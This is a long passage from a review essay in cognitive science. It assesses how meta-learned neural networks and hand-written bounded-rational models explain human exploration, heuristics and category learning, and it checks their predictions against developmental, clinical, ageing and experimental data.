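*Meta-learned models as tools to test theories of cognitive development* (Nussenbaum and Hartley, 2024), one of the 22 commentaries on the 2024 article, sets out two explanations for changes in learning with age. Children and adults may have adapted to different environments, or they may differ in cognitive capacity. A 20-year-old has both a more mature brain and eight more years of experience than a 12-year-old. Developmental researchers have found it hard to tell the two explanations apart, partly because they lacked models that predict how each would affect behaviour.

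Nussenbaum and Hartley propose using meta-learned models because a researcher can vary experience and capacity separately. Changing only the training problems simulates different experience, and changing only the cap simulates different capacity. The researcher can compare both sets of networks with people of different ages on the same task. Binz and Schulz changed only the cap in their main simulation, and only the training problems when they retrained with noisier rewards. But they did not test whether a change in experience alone could produce the adolescent pattern.

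Such a test would need a specific hypothesis about what young people have experienced. Nussenbaum and Hartley discuss the idea that childhood environments have noisier rewards and longer horizons, both of which favour exploration. This could explain why children's choices are generally more variable than adults'. It does not obviously explain why younger adolescents show less strategic directed exploration, unless they treat every game as a long one and so explore as much in short games as in long ones. In their abstract, Somerville and colleagues instead attribute part of the age difference to adolescents valuing immediate reward over new information.

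That finding suggests a third explanation, a change in preferences. An adolescent with an adult's capacity might still explore less because later rewards matter less to them. The title of another study with the horizon task, *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, fits this idea, since temporal discounting means valuing later rewards less. A researcher could easily simulate this by training networks with the same high cap but different weights on later rewards, then checking whether they also differ in directed but not random exploration. If they do, the pattern in Somerville and colleagues' data cannot by itself support an explanation based on capacity.

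Researchers can also compare people of similar age who differ in experience. *Childhood unpredictability and the development of exploration* describes a study of 10- to 13-year-olds designed to test whether children who see their environment as unpredictable explore less than their peers, as predicted. It is not obvious whether they should explore less, because a changing world offers more to find out, but what one learns goes out of date sooner. Training networks on stable and unstable problems could show which consideration is stronger in a given task.

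Nussenbaum and Hartley also suggest dividing capacity into the complexity of a network's weights and the complexity of its activity, which researchers can limit separately. Children sometimes know a rule but fail to act on it. A limit on weights might determine which rules a child can acquire, while a limit on activity might determine whether the child can use them in the moment. Nussenbaum and Hartley propose that the limit on weights may be related to changes in brain structure, and the limit on activity to changes in brain activity during learning. RR-RL² limits only the weights, so it cannot represent a child who has stored a good strategy but can't carry it out.

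They also doubt that experience and capacity are separate, because exposure to more varied environments may increase the complexity of the strategies a person can use. *Structure inference in complex environments improves from childhood to adulthood* (Harhen, 2026) reports that children and adolescents represent the structure of an environment less finely than adults do. A coarser representation takes less storage, but it is also what one would expect from someone who has seen fewer examples. A low cap in RR-RL² could likewise reflect either limited capacity or limited experience.

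Somerville and colleagues' youngest participants were 12, and their result concerned only the strategic part of random exploration. *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth* found substantial changes between childhood and adolescence in a cruder kind of random exploration that ignores the options' values. The study attributes the early use of this kind to how little computation it takes, which is broadly consistent with the noisy play of low-cap networks. The claim that random exploration does not change with age therefore holds only for a particular measure and age range.

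### Other groups on the horizon task

If description length is the resource that differs between groups, groups with less of it should show less strategic directed exploration and about the same amount of random exploration. Two clinical and ageing studies allow a rough check of this prediction, although neither was designed to test RR-RL².

Waltz, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Differential Effects of Psychotic Illness on Directed and Random Exploration*, gave the horizon task to 108 people with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder and 33 healthy volunteers. In long games, the patients increased their directed exploration less than the volunteers did (F = 6.41, p = 0.012), but the groups did not differ in strategic random exploration (F = 0.70, p = 0.40). Patients who scored higher on several cognitive tests, including estimated IQ, showed more strategic directed exploration. This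 is the pattern the networks predict, and the link with cognitive scores makes a role for capacity more plausible.

The match is weaker when the patients are examined more closely. About a fifth of them chose the lesser-known option less than a quarter of the time in both short and long games, even when it was clearly better. Only two of the volunteers did so. Uncertainty should not affect the choices of a network that lacks the resources to track it, but these patients strongly avoided it. A low cap therefore does not explain their behaviour, even though they had lower IQ and working memory scores than the other patients. Directed exploration was only slightly reduced in the remaining patients.

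Phelps and colleagues found the opposite pattern in healthy ageing when they compared 157 older with 141 younger adults. Both groups valued information more in long games than in short ones, although the older adults valued it less overall. Strategic random exploration declined with age, as the older adults' choices were less variable than the younger adults' when six choices remained. If ageing reduces the relevant resources, the networks incorrectly predict which kind of exploration changes.

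The response times suggest that these older adults may have compensated for lost resources by taking longer to choose. They answered more slowly, and a model of the decision process indicated that they gathered more evidence before choosing, perhaps because their information was noisier. RR-RL² has no response times, so it cannot represent this kind of compensation. Other evidence fits the view that the older adults had lost few resources. Phelps and colleagues excluded people with low scores on a cognitive screening test, the older group had about three more years of education, and the two groups chose the better option equally often overall.

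Brain stimulation and drugs also affect directed and random exploration separately. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random*, researchers applied magnetic stimulation to a region at the very front of the brain during the horizon task. According to Waltz and colleagues, this reduced only directed exploration. They also cite a study in which atomoxetine, a drug that acts on norepinephrine, altered only random exploration. Stimulation does not change a person's past experience, so it avoids the confusion between capacity and experience. It also acts too quickly to change stored strategies, so a selective loss of directed exploration can occur without any change in description length.

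These results are difficult to capture with a single cap. Only directed exploration changed across the caps that Binz and Schulz tested, so no choice of cap would reproduce the older adults' behavior. A model with a second limit, for example on response time or on the precision of the network's activity, might do so. It would also make the comparison with adolescents harder, because researchers would have to show which limit changes between the ages of 12 and 18.

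## Tests of bounded exploration with hand-written models

Researchers can also write a limit on computation directly into a strategy, without training a network. Binz and colleagues expected this to be more intricate than meta-learning. Several recent studies have used such hand-written models to test the hypothesis that people explore well given their limits, and they show what these models can and cannot explain.

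### Three airlines and ten routes

*Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice* (Khosravi, Kleiman-Weiner and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) studied what people carry over from one bandit problem to the next. In the experiment, 305 people chose among three fictitious airlines for ten flights on each of ten routes. After each flight they learned whether it was on time, and each on-time flight earned them half a cent. Each airline's punctuality varied between routes around a stable average. In the easiest of four conditions, the averages were 20, 50 and 80 percent and the variation was small.

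"Meta-learning" in the study's title refers to the participants' own learning. Over several routes, they learn what each airline is generally like, so they begin the next route better informed. The researchers wrote the models of this learning by hand and solved them by working backwards from the last flight of a route.

People did carry knowledge over. In the easiest condition, the number of flights they took with a route's best airline rose by about 0.29 with each new route. The odds that they would try an airline first on a new route were also 2.3 times as high if it had the best record so far. To find out how people did this, Khosravi and colleagues compared three kinds of policy:

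- **No transfer:** The traveller starts every route as if all on-time rates were equally likely, then plans ahead over the ten flights.
- **Fully integrated:** The traveller considers 125 hypotheses about the airlines' averages (five possible values for each of the three airlines). After each route, Bayes' rule gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted its outcomes better. The traveller plans the next route by averaging over all 125.
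- **Bounded:** At the start of a route, the traveller draws D hypotheses at random according to their weights, and plans the whole route as if those were the only possibilities.

The bounded policy gets closer to the fully integrated one as D increases. With D = 1, the traveller relies on a single guess for the whole route. Every policy also chooses at random on a fixed fraction of flights, and the researchers estimated that fraction from the data. The table gives the results for the easiest condition, in which 76 people made 7,600 choices.

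| Policy | Log-likelihood | Average probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, D = 1 | −5,717.6 | 0.471 |
| Bounded, D = 3 | −5,844.5 | 0.463 |
| Bounded, D = 6 | −5,970.1 | 0.456 |
| Bounded, D = 10 | −6,028.8 | 0.452 |
| No transfer | −6,062.2 | 0.450 |
| Fully integrated | −6,207.9 | 0.442 |

The single draw also fitted best in the other three conditions. As with RR-RL², the advantage is small for each choice but adds up. For the average person, the 100 choices together were about 90 times as probable under D = 1 as under the no-transfer policy. Even so, much of what people did remains unexplained. The single-draw policy matched people's choices best when it made about a third of its own choices at random, and the fully integrated policy did so when it made nearly half at random.

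The ranking looks solid. Khosravi and colleagues tested the policies on people whose data they had left out of the fitting, and on routes 6 to 10 after fitting routes 1 to 5. The single draw predicted choices better than the no-transfer and fully integrated policies in both tests, in all four conditions. It also beat a no-transfer policy whose choices become less random with practice, by 2.4 to 3.6 nats per person depending on the condition. The published comparison of RR-RL² with hand-written models did not test predictions on held-out data.

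### What the single draw represents

Khosravi and colleagues conclude that people carry over a coarse representation of their uncertainty. But the arithmetic of their models allows a simpler interpretation. Each hypothesis assigns an airline an average on-time rate μ, which counts as much as one flight's worth of experience. After s on-time flights out of n on the current route, the expected rate is

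(μ + s) / (1 + n).

Suppose the traveller gives equal weight to μ = 0.8 and μ = 0.2. After one on-time flight, the two hypotheses predict rates of 0.9 and 0.6, which average 0.75. A traveller who started from the average, μ = 0.5, would also expect 0.75. The two calculations always agree in these models because the weights of the hypotheses stay fixed during a route. The fully integrated policy is therefore the same, within a route, as planning from one average per airline, and it requires no more planning than the single-draw policy.

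D determines how much chance affects the traveller's starting expectations. In this example, a single draw sets the starting expectation for the airline at either 0.8 or 0.2, whereas the average of ten draws is usually much closer to 0.5. The good fit of D = 1 suggests that people's expectations at the start of a route vary more than a full average of their experience would. Sampling from a belief could cause this, but so could patchy memory of earlier routes or a hunch that lasts for ten flights.

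Khosravi and colleagues tested simpler policies that carry over each airline's average record without any hypotheses. The single-draw model beat all of them, including one that plans ahead, but these policies started each route from a fixed average. A fairer comparison would add random variation to that average at the start of each route. Another would add a tendency to repeat the last choice, which could also keep someone with one airline for most of a route.

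The fully integrated policy isn't the Bayes-optimal policy for the experiment either. In the example, an on-time flight makes μ = 0.8 four times as likely as μ = 0.2, so a complete Bayesian would expect a rate of 0.84 on the next flight instead of 0.75. An optimal traveller would also explore more on the first route because what they learn could help on the nine that follow, while the fully integrated policy plans only to the end of the current route. So we can't infer from its poor fit how close people come to the optimum.

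The study also does not show whether one draw is the best use of limited computation. Khosravi and colleagues cite formal analyses in which deciding from one or a few samples earns the most over time, because each sample takes time that could go towards another decision. They did not build this trade-off into their own task. Their results are good evidence that people fall short of full integration, but weaker evidence that doing so is optimal.

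### Avoiding uncertainty when everything is unfamiliar

*Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* describes an experiment in which exploration earned no immediate reward, so the only reason to prefer one option was what a person could learn from it. The 194 participants explored a simulated room with four tables, each with two decks of cards in two colours. On each trial, they chose between two of the tables and turned over a card from one of the chosen table's decks. After a random number of trials, they had to say which deck on each table had more cards of a given colour, and earned $0.25 for each correct answer.

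The researchers considered four policies, from the most demanding to the least:

1. Choose the table where the next card should reduce uncertainty most.
2. Choose the table with the most uncertainty now.
3. Choose the table with the fewest cards seen so far.
4. Choose at random.

The second policy predicted people's choices best. The researchers measured uncertainty about which deck had more cards of a colour, on a scale from 0 nats (certain) to 0.69 nats (no idea). People generally chose the more uncertain table, but they preferred the one they knew better when the two tables' uncertainties added up to more than 1.28 nats, close to the maximum of 1.39. About 22 percent of trials fell in this range. Noise alone would have weakened their usual preference without reversing it.

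The researchers call this pattern resource-rational because they think it saves effort. People who deliberated longer while exploring did better on the test, so good exploration seems to take time. Choosing the same table again was faster than switching, and people who tended to repeat choices also avoided uncertainty more. People who avoided uncertainty more even scored slightly better on the test. The researchers compared this avoidance with the effect of forgetting. When people had not seen either table for a while, their choices became more random but did not systematically reverse, which suggests that avoidance is more than a general response to difficulty.

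The evidence for a good trade-off is incomplete, however. The researchers measured the time saved by repeating a choice, but could not isolate the time saved by avoiding uncertainty. People who avoided high uncertainty also tended to strongly approach lower levels of it, which helps learning. After the researchers adjusted for this, more avoidance was associated with worse test scores. They also did not establish whether the relevant limit is in storing experiences, retrieving them or drawing inferences from them. Nobody can calculate the optimal amount of avoidance without specifying that limit and the burden it imposes.

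In some cases, a person may lose no information by choosing the better-known table. Suppose someone has seen one orange card at table 1 and nothing at table 2, and considered all colour proportions equally likely beforehand. The chance that the deck they sampled has more orange cards than the other deck at table 1 is two thirds, so the uncertainty there is 0.64 nats. Table 2 adds 0.69 nats, which brings the total to 1.33, above the threshold for avoidance. A card from the other deck at table 1 would reduce uncertainty by 0.065 nats on average, compared with 0.057 for a first card at table 2. The better-known table is more informative here because comparing two decks requires cards from both.

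The first policy, which favors the most informative card, predicted choices less well than the second over all trials, but it could still explain some of the early choices that look like avoidance. To test this, the researchers would need to compare the policies on the high-uncertainty trials alone and account for which deck people went on to sample.

### Exploring a maze and learning melodies

In both of these tasks, a choice brings information but doesn't change which options come next. *On the computational principles underlying human exploration* (Fox, Dan and Loewenstein, 2023) used mazes, where each choice also determines the next options. Participants explored rooms connected by doors, without any reward. In one maze, the first room had two doors, one leading to a room with six further doors and the other to a room with only one. Someone who only tried to use the first two doors equally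 often would choose each half the time, but people chose the door to the room with six further doors 57 percent of the time.

To explain this, the researchers gave every door an exploration value E, which starts at 1 and changes each time the explorer goes through:

new E(door) = E(door) + η[ γE(next door) − E(door) ].

The number η sets the speed of learning. Using a door lowers its value, E, because the door is now more familiar, but unexplored doors behind it keep E higher. The number γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of doors further away. If γ is zero, E depends only on how often the explorer has used the door.

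The model shows that a short hand-written rule can handle exploration with delayed consequences, but the evidence that people use it is limited. Fox and colleagues simulated the model without fitting it to individuals. Reviewers also pointed out that the study's main claims rest on 452 of the 1,052 people analysed, and that it did not compare the model with other models.

Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, separate two limits that a single cap cannot distinguish. Their study concerns memory for melodies rather than exploration. The model stores a melody as a short program: for the notes D, E, F and G, for instance, the instruction could be to start at D and rise three steps. It looks for a program that minimises

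errors in the melody + β × description length.

A higher β means a tighter limit on memory. Two further settings limit computation by capping how many candidate programs the model considers and how far back it can revise earlier decisions. The model also keeps a library of useful programs, so once it has learned a pattern, a new melody with the same pattern takes less storage and less searching.

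Of the five models, this one fit best for 53 of the 96 participants. People with a higher fitted memory capacity tended to have a lower fitted search capacity (r = −0.24). The correlation is weak, and could partly arise because the two settings compensate for each other in the fitting. Still, unlike RR-RL², the model can represent someone who remembers well but searches little. The model's library also illustrates Nussenbaum and Hartley's point that capacity and experience may not be separate.

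### Deriving a strategy from the cost of thinking

The airline researchers specified a family of strategies and estimated D from the data. A researcher using rational metareasoning would instead derive D by listing the mental operations a person could carry out, assigning each a penalty, and calculating which ones are worthwhile. An operation is worthwhile if it is expected to improve the final decision by more than its penalty.

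*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) applies this idea to a bandit in which the learner can sample the options before recommending one. In the simplest version, the learner always takes the sample that is expected to improve the recommendation most. This rule is the knowledge gradient, which Zhang and Yu used to model people's choices. In a theory of thinking, the sample could be a memory or an imagined outcome.

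Suppose a visitor has one evening left and knows that restaurant A serves a good meal 55 percent of the time, while B's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The visitor can ask a friend about one randomly chosen meal at B. If it was good, B's expected rate rises to two thirds and the visitor goes there. Otherwise, the visitor goes to A. The expected result is (0.5 × 0.667) + (0.5 × 0.55), or about 0.608 good meals, which is 0.058 more than going to A without asking. The visitor should ask if that gain outweighs the effort. Recalling a meal at B could be similarly useful, provided the memory is as informative as the friend's report.

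Looking only one sample ahead can miss cases where two samples together would change the decision but one would not. *Search as Computation Allocation* notes that this shortcut often works well in bandits, though it is not guaranteed to be optimal. A person could also choose between whole strategies instead of single operations. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), a paper on reasoning in language models, describes this choice as a bandit problem in which the learner tries strategies on different kinds of problem and finds out which give good results without taking too long.

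Policy compression sets a different limit, on how much information about the current situation a person's choices use. If Q(s, k) is the value of option k in situation s, and P(k) is how often the person chooses k across all situations, the best policy under such a limit has the form

P(k | s) ∝ P(k) × exp(βQ(s, k)).

A tighter limit means a smaller β. The exponential part is Boltzmann choice, and P(k) adds a habit. If someone chooses A 80 percent of the time overall, and A and B now look equally good, the formula still gives A an 80 percent chance. Random choice and repetition can therefore both result from using limited information well. This limit applies to using a strategy, whereas RR-RL² limits storing one. The formula takes the values Q as given, so it gives no bonus for uncertainty unless the researcher includes the benefit of future learning in Q.

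Both approaches derive behaviour by optimising under a limit, as RR-RL² does, but they rely on the researcher to specify the possible operations or the form of the decision problem, as the airline models do. If the researcher leaves out an operation that people use, the calculated optimum may be wrong for those people.

### Comparing hand-written models with trained networks

For small tasks, hand-written models need much less computation. Planning one route in the airline study means calculating values for three airlines in 5,005 possible states, while Binz and Schulz trained each network on 32 million games. Hand-written models can still take a lot of work to set up. Three draws from 125 hypotheses have 333,375 possible outcomes, and the researchers cannot observe which one a participant drew, so they approximated the likelihoods with 2,000 random samples per route. A new task may also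 need new equations, but the same training method can often be reused on new simulated problems.

The airline models are intricate, as Binz and colleagues expected, but their formulas are explicit, unlike a network's learning rule. Anyone can therefore work out that D affects the variability of starting expectations more than it affects the work of planning.

Explicit models also make it easier to change one assumption at a time. Khosravi and colleagues shortened the planning horizon to two and then five flights, replaced the rule for random choices, and gave the models wrong assumptions about the airlines' averages. The single-draw model explained the data best each time. Retraining a network after a similar change may alter several parts of its strategy at once. This helps find the best strategy under the new conditions but makes it harder to identify which part explains the data.

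Networks have an advantage over hand-written models when nobody can calculate the optimal policy. The card-table study was limited to policies that look one card ahead, because computing the best plan for a whole round was intractable. A network could train on complete rounds and receive reward only for the final answers. It might not find the best plan, but it could discover useful sequences of choices that no one had thought to write down.

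Both methods can leave out the strategy people use. A hand-written comparison includes only the strategies its researchers thought of, and the airline study, for example, left out a repetition habit. A network can find other strategies, but because it is trained for reward, it tends not to learn habits that don't increase reward within its limits. A hand-written model can include such habits directly if people have them.

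The card-table task would be well suited to combining the methods. Researchers could train networks with and without a computational limit and compare their choices with those of the hand-written policies. If the unrestricted network also preferred the better-known table when both were unfamiliar, the preference could be explained without assuming that people are saving mental effort. If only the limited networks showed the preference, the resource-rational explanation would be much stronger.

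## Experiments that change the limit or the training problems

Researchers can change a network's computational limit or its training problems and then retrain it. Several studies, mostly on tasks other than bandits, have changed one or both and compared the resulting behaviour with people's. These studies are relevant to exploration because RR-RL² also depends on a limit and a set of training problems, and either could produce a good fit.

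### A network with one hidden unit

People make two opposite mistakes when they combine a base rate (how common something is) with evidence about a particular case. Suppose 20 percent of a factory's parts are faulty, and a test that is right 80 percent of the time flags a part. In every 100 parts, the test correctly flags 16 and wrongly flags another 16, so the chance that this part is faulty is 50 percent. Someone who ignores the base rate answers 80 percent, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect. Someone who gives the test too little weight answers closer to 20 percent, a mistake called conservatism.

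In *A theory of learning to infer*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) tried to explain why people give too little weight to prior probabilities in some studies and too little weight to new evidence in others. They trained a neural network on many inference problems and varied the number of hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. Binz and colleagues (2024) report that a network with just one hidden unit reproduced many human biases, including these two. Removing hidden units mainly limits the computation behind each answer, whereas RR-RL² limits storage.

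A simpler case shows how one limit can lead to opposite errors. Suppose a learner can use either the base rate or the test result, but not both. If base rates in its training problems stay between 40 and 60 percent and tests are right 90 percent of the time, it does best to rely on the tests. If base rates are either 10 or 90 percent and tests are right only 60 percent of the time, it does best to rely on the base rates. In the faulty-part problem, the first learner would overestimate the risk and the second would underestimate it. Both err because of the limit, but the training problems determine the direction of the error.

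### One good reason or equal weights

In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022) varied both the computational limit and the training problems in simulations, then tested the predictions on people. In their example, someone chooses between film A, which has the higher rating, and film B, which has a known director and an Oscar. Someone using one-reason choice considers the rating the best guide, ignores the rest and picks A. Someone using equal weighting counts the points in each film's favour and picks B. A more thorough person would weight each attribute by its importance and add up the results.

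Psychologists have long disagreed about how often people take these shortcuts. Studies have found the shortcuts mostly when using information requires money, time or memory. In one experiment reviewed in the study, researchers classified 72 percent of participants as one-reason deciders under a heavy memory load, and 56 percent without it. When information was freely available, most studies found that people combined several attributes.

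The model is a recurrent network that predicts which of two options is better from the differences x₁ to x₄ between their attributes. It produces a weight for each attribute, and its prediction is roughly

P(A is better) = Φ( (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄) / (√2 σ) ),

where σ is the noise in the outcomes. (The full version also allows for the network's uncertainty about the weights.) After every choice, the network receives the correct answer and revises the weights. Its strategy is therefore easy to read off, since a single large weight means one-reason choice and four similar weights mean equal weighting. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises description length, much as in RR-RL², except that the researchers set the strength of the penalty directly.

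Each task had ten choices and its own true weights, drawn from a standard normal distribution. Binz and colleagues trained networks in three environments:

- **Known ranking:** the attributes come in order of importance, but a high value may be good or bad.
- **Known directions:** a high value is always good, but the order of importance is unknown.
- **Neither:** the network has to learn both from the outcomes.

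Binz and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal the weights were. For four weights, it runs from 0, when all are the same size, to 0.75, when only one is nonzero. With the penalty, the networks' coefficients were close to the maximum when the ranking was known, close to zero when the directions were known, and spread across the whole range when neither was known. Without the penalty, the networks tended to use the heuristics at first but often weighed several attributes after more outcomes. Binz and colleagues concluded that adapting to the environment does not produce the heuristics unless resources are also limited.

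Knowing the ranking of the attributes makes one shortcut easier, and knowing their directions makes another easier. Suppose the true weights are 1.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the attributes are independent and equally variable. Choosing by the most important attribute alone then agrees with the full weighted sum in 82 percent of choices, and so does choosing by an unweighted sum of all four. A learner who knows the ranking can use the first shortcut after finding out whether high values of the top attribute are good or bad, while one who knows the directions can use the second without learning anything. A learner who knows neither has to work much harder to use either shortcut, so it gains less by giving up the full weighting.

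### Testing the predictions on people

In the first experiment, 28 students at the University of Marburg each completed 30 tasks of ten choices. For each choice, they saw two aliens, each described by four numbers, predicted which would win a sports competition, and then learned which had won. The numbers were listed on the screen in order of importance, and participants were told this. The cover story kept them from using what they knew about real sports.

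Participants chose correctly 68 percent of the time, and 26 of the 28 did better than chance. Their accuracy was within the range expected from one-reason choice and below that of an ideal observer that weighs all four attributes. They improved over the ten choices within a task (p < 0.001) but not over the 30 tasks (p = 0.51). This is consistent with a model in which people, like a trained network, already have a learning strategy when they start the session rather than acquiring one during it.

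Of the other two experiments, one told people the directions and the other gave them no extra information. Across all three, Binz and colleagues concluded that the vast majority of participants used a shortcut when it made the best use of limited resources. Without information about ranking or direction, people gave the attributes different weights and combined them.

This is better evidence than a good fit to existing data, because the simulations came before the experiments and the same penalty led to three different strategies in three environments. A general preference for simple strategies would not explain why the strategy changed with the environment. The prediction about directions was less novel, because a 2009 study had already found that people move towards equal weighting when they know the directions.

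The first experiment also has a simple alternative explanation. The most important number was always at the top of the list, so a participant who read only the first line would look like someone who decides using one reason. Shuffling the lines and printing each number's rank in importance beside it would distinguish the two explanations. But reading habits would not explain why participants weighted the numbers equally in the other condition.

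The experiments support the existence of a limit more strongly than they support a limit on storage in particular. Binz and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis in which one-reason choice is rational when time is short. Moskovitz and colleagues also used the known-ranking task, to test a model with a default policy and a penalty for overriding it. They reduced that penalty to study the effect of making it easier to weigh several attributes. If several limits favour the same shortcut, observing that people use it does not show which limit they face. Adding time pressure or a memory load in all three conditions would help distinguish the limits, because description length should not change within a session.

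### When learning is worth its cost

With known directions, the best limited strategy involved almost no learning. Lange and Sprekeler (2020) examined more generally when a network should learn within its lifetime and when it should follow a fixed habit. According to Binz and colleagues (2024), Lange and Sprekeler changed the training environments and repeated the same meta-learning procedure for each. The trained networks ranged from ones that explored and learned to ones with a hard-coded response, depending on how varied and complex the tasks were and how long the network had to act. Exploring was worthwhile when the lifetime was long, but when it was short, it was best to settle for small rewards that were easy to find.

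The reasons are easy to see in a simplified case. Suppose one of two foods is worth one point and the other nothing. A fixed habit picks the better food in a fraction p of environments. A learner always finds the better food but spends its first k choices without reward to do so. Over a life of n choices, the habit earns pn points on average and the learner earns n − k, so learning is better when

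n(1 − p) > k.

If k is 3 and the habit is right in 90 percent of environments, learning is worthwhile only in lives of more than 30 choices. If the environments are more varied and the habit is right in 60 percent of them, eight choices are enough. A harder task raises k, so life must be longer for learning to be worthwhile.

This example explains why someone doesn't learn without assuming any limit on the network. A low fitted cap in RR-RL² could therefore also reflect a world where habits usually work and opportunities are brief. Lange and Sprekeler's networks show that this explanation is coherent. The 2024 article doesn't describe any comparison with human data, so it gives no reason to prefer this explanation for any particular group of people.

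### Grids with and without a rule

Changing the training problems doesn't always remove a difference between networks and people. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) gave networks and people a series of 7 × 7 grids of white tiles. Clicking on a tile reveals whether it is red or blue, and the aim is to uncover all the red tiles and as few blue ones as possible. In some grids, structured rules determined where the red tiles were. The researchers generated the other grids without such rules, but matched the statistics of their patterns to those of the first set.

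People found the rule-based grids easier, whereas networks learned the grids without rules more easily. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues trained networks only on rule-based grids to test whether this difference arose because people have met more rule-based patterns in everyday life. Even these networks did better on the grids without rules.

The result is surprising because a rule can make the task much easier. For example, if the red tiles always fill one complete row or column, there are only 14 possible patterns. Finding one red tile narrows them down to two, and one click beside it shows which is right. A network that had learned the rule should benefit from it. The training problems evidently followed the rule, but the networks did not learn to use it as people do.

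Kumar and colleagues reduced the mismatch by training the networks to reproduce people's ordinary-language descriptions of the grids as well as to play. The networks then performed better and showed preferences more like people's. A phrase such as "the middle row is red" replaces seven facts, so learning to produce it may lead a network to represent the row as one thing.

However, the descriptions contain information about how people see the patterns, so the improved networks no longer test whether rewards and limits alone produce human-like behaviour. A useful comparison would be a network with a tight limit and no descriptions. If that network also came to favour rules, a tight limit could explain the human preference for them. Otherwise, language or some other source of abstractions would be a more plausible explanation.

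### Training problems from a language model

In most of these studies, researchers designed the process that generated the training problems. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, instead obtained the problems from a language model, Anthropic's Claude 2. They first asked it for the names of related quantities, such as calorie intake and weight, and then for numerical values. They trained networks on thousands of these problems and called the result ERMI ("ecologically rational meta-learned inference"). The networks had no explicit resource limit. They compared the networks with people in 15 experiments on learning relationships between quantities, sorting objects into categories and choosing between options.

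The first domain allows a direct comparison with a hand-made prior, taken from the earlier Bayesian model whose assumptions Binz and colleagues had criticised. About 75 percent of the language model's relationships were linear, compared with nearly 99 percent under that prior. In one experiment, 177 people looked at scatter plots and drew the relationships they thought lay behind them. Jagadish and colleagues trained one network, ERMI, on the language model's tasks and another on the hand-made prior, and fitted neither to the drawings. Within the range of the plotted points, ERMI's mean squared error was 0.017, against 0.026 for the other network. When people had to extrapolate, the errors were 0.022 and 0.042. These results support the language model's mixture of relationships, although only over this one alternative.

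For category learning, the researchers used a classic set of six problems in which each object has three features, such as shape, size and colour. In type 1, one feature determines the category. Type 2 depends on a combination of two features, types 3 to 5 combine a rule with exceptions, and type 6 requires memorising every object. The table gives average error rates.

| Problem | People | ERMI | Network trained on linear categories |
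|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 2.0% | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| Type 2 | 5.7% | 8.9% | 40.9% |
| Type 3 | 10.2% | 8.6% | 24.0% |
| Type 4 | 11.2% | 8.3% | 14.3% |
| Type 5 | 12.1% | 8.9% | 28.8% |
| Type 6 | 20.5% | 11.7% | 42.0% |

ERMI is much closer to people overall than the network trained on hand-made linear problems. The averages do not fully support Jagadish and colleagues' claim that ERMI's learning curves follow the same order of difficulty as people's. People found type 2 easier than types 3, 4 and 5, while ERMI made slightly more errors on type 2 than on those three. The linear network was also easy to beat on type 2, because no linear boundary separates those categories.

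The fits to individual choices included stronger competing models. For each model, Jagadish and colleagues estimated the share of the population that it describes best. In an experiment with 96 adults on the first four problem types, that share was 43 percent for ERMI and 41 percent for Anderson's rational model of categorisation, with standard errors of 5 points. This comparison may favour the rational model, because the researchers did not penalise it for parameters taken from an earlier study. In a second experiment with 60 people, the shares were 32 percent for ERMI, 24 percent for a model that compares new objects with remembered examples, and 20 percent for a rule-based model. ERMI had the largest share in both experiments, but other models probably described many people better.

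### Whether the heuristics need a limit

For choices between options, Jagadish and colleagues returned to the alien experiments and reported that ERMI used one-reason choice when the ranking was known and equal weighting when the directions were known, without any cap on description length. This seems to contradict the 2022 study. If the result holds, the right training problems could replace the limit.

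The figures are less clear than that. ERMI's average Gini coefficient in the ranking condition was 0.34, less than half the maximum for four attributes. The weights in the earlier example (1.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2) have a coefficient of 0.35, and a strategy with those weights uses more than one reason. Weights drawn at random from the distribution behind the alien tasks average about 0.3, so ERMI's weights were only slightly more unequal than the true ones. The capped networks of 2022, by contrast, came close to the maximum.

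The training problems may be partly responsible. When Jagadish and colleagues asked Claude 2 to list attributes in order of importance, the first attribute was the most predictive in only 52 percent of tasks, compared with 44 percent when they didn't ask for an order. Training on such lists would therefore do little to make a network rely on the first attribute alone.

The result for known directions is more convincing. ERMI's average coefficient was 0.07, close to equal weighting. However, an uncapped network trained on hand-made tasks gave similar results in the same study, so the problems generated by the language model were not necessarily the cause. Jagadish and colleagues summarised their networks with average coefficients for the tenth choice, while the 2022 study examined the full spread of coefficients, which an average can hide.

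The fits to people don't settle the matter either. ERMI was the best model for an estimated 73 percent of people in the experiment with two attributes and 63 percent in the one with four. People in both experiments were told neither the ranking nor the directions, so neither experiment tested the conditions in which the capped networks predict a shortcut. The models compared with ERMI included one-reason choice, equal weighting and two other networks, but not the capped network. A fair test would fit networks with and without a cap, trained on each set of problems, to people in all three conditions.

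Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2025), in *Bounded Ecologically Rational Meta-learned Inference Explains Human Category Learning*, added a limit to networks trained on tasks generated by a language model. They cite Herbert Simon's comparison of behaviour to scissors, whose two blades are the environment and the actor's computational capabilities. The limited network explained people's choices better than eight other models in two category-learning experiments. Comparing it with an unlimited network trained on exactly the same tasks would show what the limit contributes.

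### Two repairs for the same misfit

A researcher who can change both the computational limit and the model's assumptions about the world can correct almost any mismatch with people's behavior by changing either one. The insect example shows how closely the effects of the two changes can match. After three specimens with an average length of 14.3 cm, the Bayes-optimal prediction for the next was 13.8 cm. Suppose a person predicts 13.0 cm instead.

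One repair is to assume that the average lengths of species have a standard deviation of 1.7 cm instead of 3 cm, which changes the optimal prediction to 13.0 cm. The other keeps the standard deviation at 3 cm and adds a limit: the person remembers the average of the three lengths but gives it only the weight of a single measurement. This person also predicts 13.0 cm, so further analysis of this one prediction cannot distinguish the two repairs.

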